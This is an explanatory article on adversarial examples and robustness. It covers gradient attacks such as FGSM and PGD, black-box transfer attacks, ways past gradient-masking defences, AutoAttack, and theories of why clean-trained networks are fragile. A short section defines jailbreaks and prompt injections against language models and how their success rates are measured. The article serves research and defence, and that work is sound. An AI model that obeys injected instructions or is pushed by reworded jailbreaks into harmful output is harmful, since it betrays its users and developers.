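# Adversarial Robustness With and Without Training on Attacks: What Clean Data and Adversarial Training Can Achieve

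## What is an adversarial attack, and how is resistance to it measured?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Spammers did this by hand in the early 2000s, padding their emails with innocent words until the filter let them through. Adversarial attacks became a large research field after about 2014, when Christian Szegedy and others showed that neural networks fail on pictures that people can't tell apart from ones the networks get right. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in malware detectors, speech systems and language models.

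Much of the field works on defence, which means building models that keep giving the right answer under attack. This has proved hard to achieve and almost as hard to measure. Many published defences looked strong mainly because their inventors tested them with weak attacks.

### The definition, and the size of a change

Images are the easiest place to be exact. To a computer an image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A classifier turns that list into a score for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose the correct class is y. The attacker adds a second list of numbers, the perturbation δ, and x + δ is an adversarial example if two conditions hold:

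- the classifier's answer on x + δ is not y;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

The budget has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Without a budget, the definition would be useless, because an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error.

There are several ways to measure the size of a perturbation δ. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, with brightness values (100, 150, 200, 50) on a scale from 0 to 255. One attacker changes every pixel by 8, so δ = (+8, −8, +8, −8). Another changes only the third pixel, by 16, so δ = (0, 0, +16, 0). The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any pixel, which is 8 for the first attacker and 16 for the second. The ℓ2 size is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 16 for both. Both perturbations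 therefore fit within an ℓ2 budget of 16, but only the first fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 8.

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. The standard budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted them from earlier work. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, which is well over the ℓ2 budget. That budget does let an attacker move a single value by half its full range, far more than the ℓ∞ budget allows.

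A budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what a defence should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Capabilities depend on the domain. Someone disguising malware can change any number of bytes, as long as the program still runs and does its damage. Real attackers of image systems don't keep to 8/255 either, and Carlini and colleagues admit that such budgets are a poor match for real threats. They defend the budgets on the grounds that they make a claim of robustness precise enough to refute, and that a model that fails under these tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This seems right, but withstanding these changes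 doesn't show that a model is safe in use.

### How an attacker finds the change

Trying random changes is far too slow, so attackers use the same methods that train the model. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the loss. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

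The same calculation, with the weights held fixed and the input allowed to vary, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is written ∇ₓL and has one number for each colour value. A positive number means that raising the value makes the model more wrong, and a negative number means that lowering it does. The loss is very sensitive to a colour value if its number is large, whether positive or negative.

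The simplest attack that uses this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack changes every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the gradient for the four-pixel image is (0.5, −2.0, 0.1, −0.3) and the budget is 8, the attacked image is (108, 142, 208, 42). Only the signs of the gradient's entries matter, because an ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. The method is crude but effective. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong. A stronger network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

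FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and trusts it all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks the direction again at each one. In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
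2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If any value has gone over the budget, push it back to the limit. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it can range from 92 to 108. From a random start at 105, two steps of 2 could take it to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. By then the other pixels have moved too, so the gradient for this one may have changed sign, and the next step would then lower it to 106. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

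Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This has held up well for their own models but not for many other defences, because of problems with those defences' gradients.

### What the attacker knows

Both attacks need the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attack by someone who has the weights is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls everything in between gray-box, such as an attack by someone who knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

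Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, seeing only the label it gave each image they sent. They used these labels to train a substitute model on a small set of images. They then generated new images by altering existing ones in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the hosted model label them, and trained the substitute again. They ran an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute, whose weights they knew, and sent the resulting images to the hosted model, which misclassified 84.24% of them. The same approach reached 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. Attacks that carry over from one model to another in this way are called transfer attacks.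 Other black-box attacks skip the substitute and try random changes to the image, keeping those that lower the target's score for the correct class.

Defence research mostly assumes a white-box attacker. This follows a principle from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a key secret, or draw fresh random numbers for each input, but shouldn't count on the method staying hidden.

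### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and weak attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, but nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, because the number of possible perturbations is enormous and the problem is NP-hard even for very small networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack may cause errors on some of those images, so this figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

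The bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model, trained on PGD attacks, in several ways at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy of the same kind | 64.2% |
| FGSM | the model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the model itself | 50.0% |
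| PGD, 20 steps | the model itself | 45.8% |

The model is the same in every row. A researcher who had stopped at the second row could have announced an almost invulnerable classifier.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make results comparable. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack is a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

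AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models that was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). For comparison, the leaderboard also lists an undefended model, a large network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%, below the 10% expected from guessing at random among the ten classes.

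### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Many defences looked better than they were, most often because of gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it pushes the model's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published model with this problem. It seemed to keep 79.67% accuracy under a PGD variant with the usual loss, but it kept only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. In another case the two figures were 89.48% and 0.00%.

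Some defences disrupt the gradients that attackers use, whether deliberately or as a result of their design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on this disruption. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The workarounds were fairly simple. An attacker can replace the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

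They also listed warning signs, the most telling of which is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one, since an attacker with more information shouldn't do worse. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the signs do not cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still owe its apparent strength to bad gradients.

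A defence has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that particular defence. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for example, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input make the output jump and the gradient becomes useless. Its original evaluation gave 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with most of the final reduction coming from Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Because of this result, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

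By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their own inventors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, mostly with attacks simpler than the inventors' own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If so, AutoAttack is a minimum standard, as Croce and Hein also describe it. No standard test reliably measures the robustness of models with random components, zero gradients or an optimisation loop that runs on each input, so RobustBench excludes them, and robustness figures for such models deserve extra suspicion.

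### From images to language models

Text has no natural ε, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a page of nonsense may leave the underlying request unchanged. Threat models for language models therefore tend to specify who may write which part of the input.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who takes a request that the model's developers trained it to refuse and rewords it, or adds text to it, until the model complies. The model should still refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for a user. The model should ignore those instructions and continue with the user's task.

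The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks a jailbreak test down into a set of harmful requests, a method for transforming them, and a judge (a person or another model) that decides whether each response counts as a success. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model under attack stays the same. The number of tries matters as much. If an attack works 2% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who can make 100 tries succeeds about 87% of the time, so either figure could be reported for the same model. The rate also depends on the attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the best single setting of an attack with the combined reach of all the settings tested,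 and found a gap of 18 to 33 percentage points across two families of attack and three models. As with images, testing with a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

### Three routes to resistance

A developer can train a model on clean data alone and try to get correct answers on attacked inputs through the choice of data, architecture or processing. Adversarial training uses attacked inputs as training examples, with the correct response as the target. A detector is meant to recognise attacked inputs so that the system can reject them.

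Detection has a different aim from the other two, because a system can flag an input without answering it. This hardly matters for a jailbreak, where refusal is the right response anyway. But a car that flags a doctored stop sign still has to decide whether to stop, and an assistant that discards an email because it contains a planted instruction has blocked the attack but hasn't done what its user asked.

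## Why does a model trained only on clean data fail under small changes?

Researchers have debated the cause since 2013 and have not agreed on a single explanation. They disagree over whether it is the arithmetic of inputs with thousands of values, the patterns in the training data, the training procedure, or the way a network stores what it has learned. The answer matters because each explanation suggests a different defence.

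### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They found a hard-to-see change that worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier at the time, labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches.

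Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify every image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel, almost twice as large, caused no errors.

Changes made to fool one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into two halves, trained a network on each half, and made adversarial examples for one of the networks. When they enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the examples fooled the other network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Because the networks shared no training images, the weakness couldn't be a quirk of one training set.

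Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets that random noise almost never lands in, even though there is one near almost every image. This would explain why noise is harmless, but not why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since there is no obvious reason for two networks to have their pockets in the same places.

### Many tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Most of what a network does is multiply its inputs by weights and add up the results, and they argued that this nearly linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many values.

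Take a classifier that computes a single score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. The score then rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one value moves the score by at most 0.0314 × 0.01 = 0.000314. But if all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by 3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.96. If each change goes up or down at random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. A cat photo with a score of 0.5 would stay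 well above zero after the random change, but the attacker could lower its score to about −0.46.

In this example the aligned change is 55 times as powerful as the random one, which is why noise does so little. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. Alignment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Networks that learn the same task tend to have similar weights, so an attack aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with the other's. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by attacking a deep network and showing the attacked digits to a simple linear classifier. When both got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. They also found that the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances as they moved an image further in the attack direction, rather than appearing only in pockets.

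The linear account explains how tiny changes can add up, but not why they do so in a trained model. Suppose that all 3,072 weights are +0.01, so that the score measures brightness. The attacker can still move the score by 0.96. But if the images in one class are brighter than those in the other by 0.3 on average, their average scores differ by about 9.2, and the attacker can't move a typical image's score across a dividing line halfway between them. A linear model is fragile only if its weights produce a small difference between the classes' scores compared with how far the attacker can move them, so something in the data or the training must lead it to such weights. There is also evidence that linearity doesn't fully explain fragility in deep networks, since some adversarial examples don't follow the linear approximation, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

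### Fragile patterns that help on clean data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises both of those objections and argues that the fragile weights come from the data. The paper defines a feature as any number that can be computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every image, and non-robust otherwise.

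A faint texture could make certain pixels 0.02 brighter in cat photos and 0.02 darker in dog photos. People would never notice it, but it would predict the label, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 could reverse it. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over such a texture.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. To make a "robust" version, they started with an adversarially trained model. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the model's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the original. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. The adjusted image should contain the patterns that the robust model uses and little else that predicts the label. They trained a new network on these images without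 attacks and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a model trained without attacks in place of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
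| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the images contain the right patterns, so the training method can't be the only cause of the failure. The result held when Ilyas and colleagues attacked the network with as many as 2,500 steps of PGD. But this approach doesn't replace adversarial training, because the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the information about which patterns to keep came from a model trained on attacks.

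In their other experiment, they took an ordinary model, changed each training image slightly (within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5) until the model misclassified it, and relabelled the image with that wrong class. A picture of a deer that the model now classified as a dog was labelled "dog". To a person, almost every label in this set looks wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered, correctly labelled test images when the wrong classes were random, compared with about 10% for guessing. The adversarial changes must therefore contain patterns that also help recognise real dogs.

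The random version has a possible flaw. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that an attack towards "dog" may also add a faint trace of ordinary, robust dog features. Goh estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy on a dataset of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a version that rules this out, in which every class has a fixed wrong label, so that all deer become "dogs". A network that relied on the visible features in that set would misclassify clean images, since everything labelled "dog" looks like a deer. The network still classified 43.7% of the clean test images correctly, which is hard to explain unless fragile patterns carry real information about the classes.

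The same idea explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile patterns, so an attack that reverses those patterns will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label set. The better a design learned from it, the more often attacks made for the original model also fooled an ordinary network of that design.

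### Some adversarial examples are plain bugs

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that adversarial examples without any useful pattern in them also exist. To build some, Nakkiran changed PGD so that each step pushes one network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten other networks on the right one. This removes whatever the networks have in common. At a budget of 8/255, the new attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But only 0.8% of the attacks also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

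Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with these attacks, and the network learned almost nothing useful. It classified 2.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 23.7% after training on PGD attacks in the same set-up.

Nakkiran also showed that a model can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a large network had trained on 10,000 such images until it memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost any test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by bending its decision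 boundary around the mislabelled images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer and that models trained on them learned nothing, which fits the idea that attacks transfer because of shared patterns.

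Both sides appear to be partly right. PGD seems to find mostly patterns that different models share, but a deliberate search also finds bugs. A white-box attacker can use either. The bugs are less useful to an attacker who has to work through a substitute model, because they don't transfer between models.

### Traces that clean training leaves in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace the problem to the training procedure. They study a mathematical model in which every image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary, much as a photo combines a few kinds of edge and texture. In a good network, each neuron would respond to one pattern. But every step of clean training also pushes a neuron's weights slightly towards whatever correlates with the label, which includes a little of nearly every pattern. Each neuron therefore ends up with its main pattern plus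 a faint blend of many unrelated ones, which they call a dense mixture.

The mixture has little effect on how the neuron responds to clean images. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns at right angles to one another, and a neuron has learned a weight of 0.01 on each. An image that contains 50 of them at strength 1, with random signs, moves the neuron by about 0.01 × √50, or 0.07. An attacker can instead add all 10,000 patterns at strength 0.01, with signs that match the weights. This perturbation has only a seventh of the image's ℓ2 length, but it moves the neuron by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, or 14 times as much as the image did. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with hidden patterns in place of pixels. Allen-Zhu and Li add a reason why training produces the bad weights.

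*Feature Purification* proves that, for two-layer networks on this kind of data, clean training gives almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. It also proves that adversarial training fixes the problem by removing the mixtures while leaving the main patterns largely in place, which the paper calls purification. The mixtures come from the data and the training method, not from the random starting weights, so separately trained networks share them and attacks transfer between the networks.

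Real networks show some of the same signs. Allen-Zhu and Li put clean-trained networks through adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and compared each neuron's weights before and after. Most neurons kept nearly the same direction, with a similarity of around 0.8 or higher, where 1 means identical. Yet the robust accuracy of one ResNet-34 rose from 0% to over 42%. So a small part of the weights seems to cause much of the fragility. Showing that this part is the predicted mixture is harder, because nobody knows the true dictionary of patterns for photographs.

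### Too many features for the space

The most recent explanation comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network represent. Many researchers in that field think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent many more features if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are active on any ordinary input, so they rarely interfere with each other.

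The price is interference. If feature j has direction vⱼ and strength aⱼ, and all directions have length 1, the network reads its value as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. On clean inputs the sum is small. But suppose that 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1. An attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as if the target feature were fully present.

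Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and are trained to reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features when each one is rarer in the data, so the experimenter can control the amount of superposition. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition tended to suffer more damage from attacks, except that vulnerability dipped at the point where features pair up in exactly opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In the networks they compared, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

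Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the last stage of the classifier, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images under PGD attack activated 351. Images attacked with FGSM, the one-step method, activated only 128. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition.

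This last result has another possible explanation. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, then fewer features remain and less packing is necessary. Superposition would then fall as a result of robustness, without having caused the fragility. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't vary superposition in a real network to test the effect on robustness.

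Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built a toy model of this account. Of its 100 features, 30 were strong and represented robust features, and 70 were 30 times weaker and represented non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop all 70 weak features and no strong ones at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. This result connects the two explanations, but the set-up nearly guarantees it, because the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, several times the largest value a weak feature could take. Elimadi also left out the levels of rarity at which the effect wouldn't appear.

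Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They gave small networks an artificial task in which the correct class can always be computed, even after an attack, and forced the networks to represent many classes in few dimensions. They then predicted the best attack from the overlaps between classes. The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. However, the networks were linear, and in a linear network those overlaps largely determine which attack PGD finds, so the close match is less impressive than it sounds.

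In other toy experiments, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the network had one dimension per class and hence no superposition. Attacks transferred more often between separately trained networks when their features were arranged similarly. Only 5% transferred when the data left the arrangement open and the networks learned different ones, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them.

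Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, on real images, with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they measured how each attack affected the eight classes that were neither the original nor the target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship". When the narrow layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted these side effects well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without the narrow layer, it was 0.14 under mild weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and 0.79 under strong weight decay, which reduced the number of dimensions the networks used from 29 to 6.

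These experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but they also weaken the idea that it is the main cause everywhere. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have plenty of dimensions for ten classes, yet attackers fool them easily. Overlap between class directions can't explain much of this vulnerability, though overlap between features in earlier layers, which is harder to measure, still might. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li's model supports this, because the network is fragile even though its patterns are all at right angles to each other.

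### What each explanation implies for a cure

Most of these explanations can be true together. Nearly all of them involve small effects that add up, but they differ on where those effects come from. They also conflict over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on the network, so the same feature could be robust in a network where its direction is separate from the ones that decide the answer, and fragile in another.

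If linearity causes these failures, less linear models should help. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function networks, which give confident answers only close to their training examples. These still got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but their average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with about 60% on clean digits. However, they generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't train deeper versions that both resisted attacks and fit the training data. The linear account also implies that some simple remedies will fail. Random noise added in training mostly cancels out, and networks trained with it still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong. Averaging twelve networks doesn't help much if they are all vulnerable in the same directions, and an attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%.

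If adversarial examples are bugs, they should disappear with cleaner labels, more data, and stopping training before the network memorises errors in the data, as they did with the black and white squares. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, these steps can't be enough for photographs, because a model that learns clean data better will also learn the fragile patterns better. On their view, training has to steer the model away from those patterns, through either attacks or altered data. Because the patterns are useful for classification, giving them up will often reduce accuracy on clean data.

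If superposition causes the vulnerability, it should shrink when the network has more dimensions, represents fewer features, or arranges its features so that they interfere less. Gorton and Lewis suspect that a trade-off is unavoidable, because packing features together lets a network do the work of a much larger one. But vulnerability dips when features form opposite pairs, so a better arrangement might achieve part of the gain in robustness without dropping features.

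Allen-Zhu and Li's theory is the most encouraging for achieving robustness without training on attacks. In their theoretical model, the robust network also solves the clean task perfectly, but clean training finds a different perfect solution. A training method with a different bias could in principle find the robust network from clean data alone, without losing clean accuracy. In their experiments on real images, however, the ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell from over 80% to a little over 65% as it became robust.

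## Would more clean data or a larger model be enough?

Larger models trained on more data usually have higher clean accuracy. Whether they also become robust depends on three conditions: a robust model of that size must exist, the training data must contain enough information to identify it, and ordinary training must find it. A larger model helps with the first condition, and more data helps with the second. Several theorems about small networks suggest that ordinary training can fail to find a robust model however large the network or the dataset is.

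### How large a robust model has to be

Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower limit on model size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a model's output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input, anywhere in the input space. Suppose the labels are −1 and +1. If L is 1, an attacker must change the input by a length of at least 2 to turn an output of +1 into −1. If L is 50, a change of 0.04 might be enough.

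Take n training examples with d values each, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit, with L around 1, needs about nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

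| Parameters | Lower limit on L for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 154 million | 1 |

The proof starts from the fact that, in many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can't be close to +1 on a large share of them and close to −1 on another large share. If the labels are coin flips, the chance that any one function fits all n of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That chance is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

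The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels are partly random, even for someone who knows the input.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant. Gaussian clouds and points spread evenly over a sphere have it, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.

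*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version of the law without the second assumption. The first assumption matters more in practice, because the law does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise. For example, Nakkiran's network for black and white squares was robust until it memorised the wrong labels.

The table is a rough guide at best. Photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the required size. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, the largest networks anyone had trained for robustness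 on it had about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. A restatement of the law in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) also has a factor of at most 1/512 in front of the square root, which would bring every limit in the table close to zero. The law is better evidence for how sensitivity scales than for the size any particular network needs.

Size is necessary under these assumptions, but it isn't sufficient. The law only gives a lower bound on L, and a huge model's L can be far above it. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit exists with n(d + 1) parameters, but their construction places a small bump of the right sign at each training image and outputs zero everywhere else. It only stores the training set and gives no answer for a new image that is far from all the old ones.

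### How much data it takes to identify a robust model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a simple task in which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy but high robust accuracy takes many more. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, and the average image of class −1 is the average image of class +1 with every sign reversed.

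Suppose an image has 10,000 values, every value in the pattern is +1 or −1, and each image adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. The noise hides the pattern in any single value. But a linear classifier that uses the values of just one training image of class +1 as its weights classifies nearly every clean image correctly. A new image of class +1 scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its score is almost never negative.

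These weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,000, enough to flip the classification of around half of the images. If the learner averages ten training images, most of the noise cancels and the average weight shrinks to about 1.5. The typical score is still 10,000, but the attacker can now lower it by only about 3,800.

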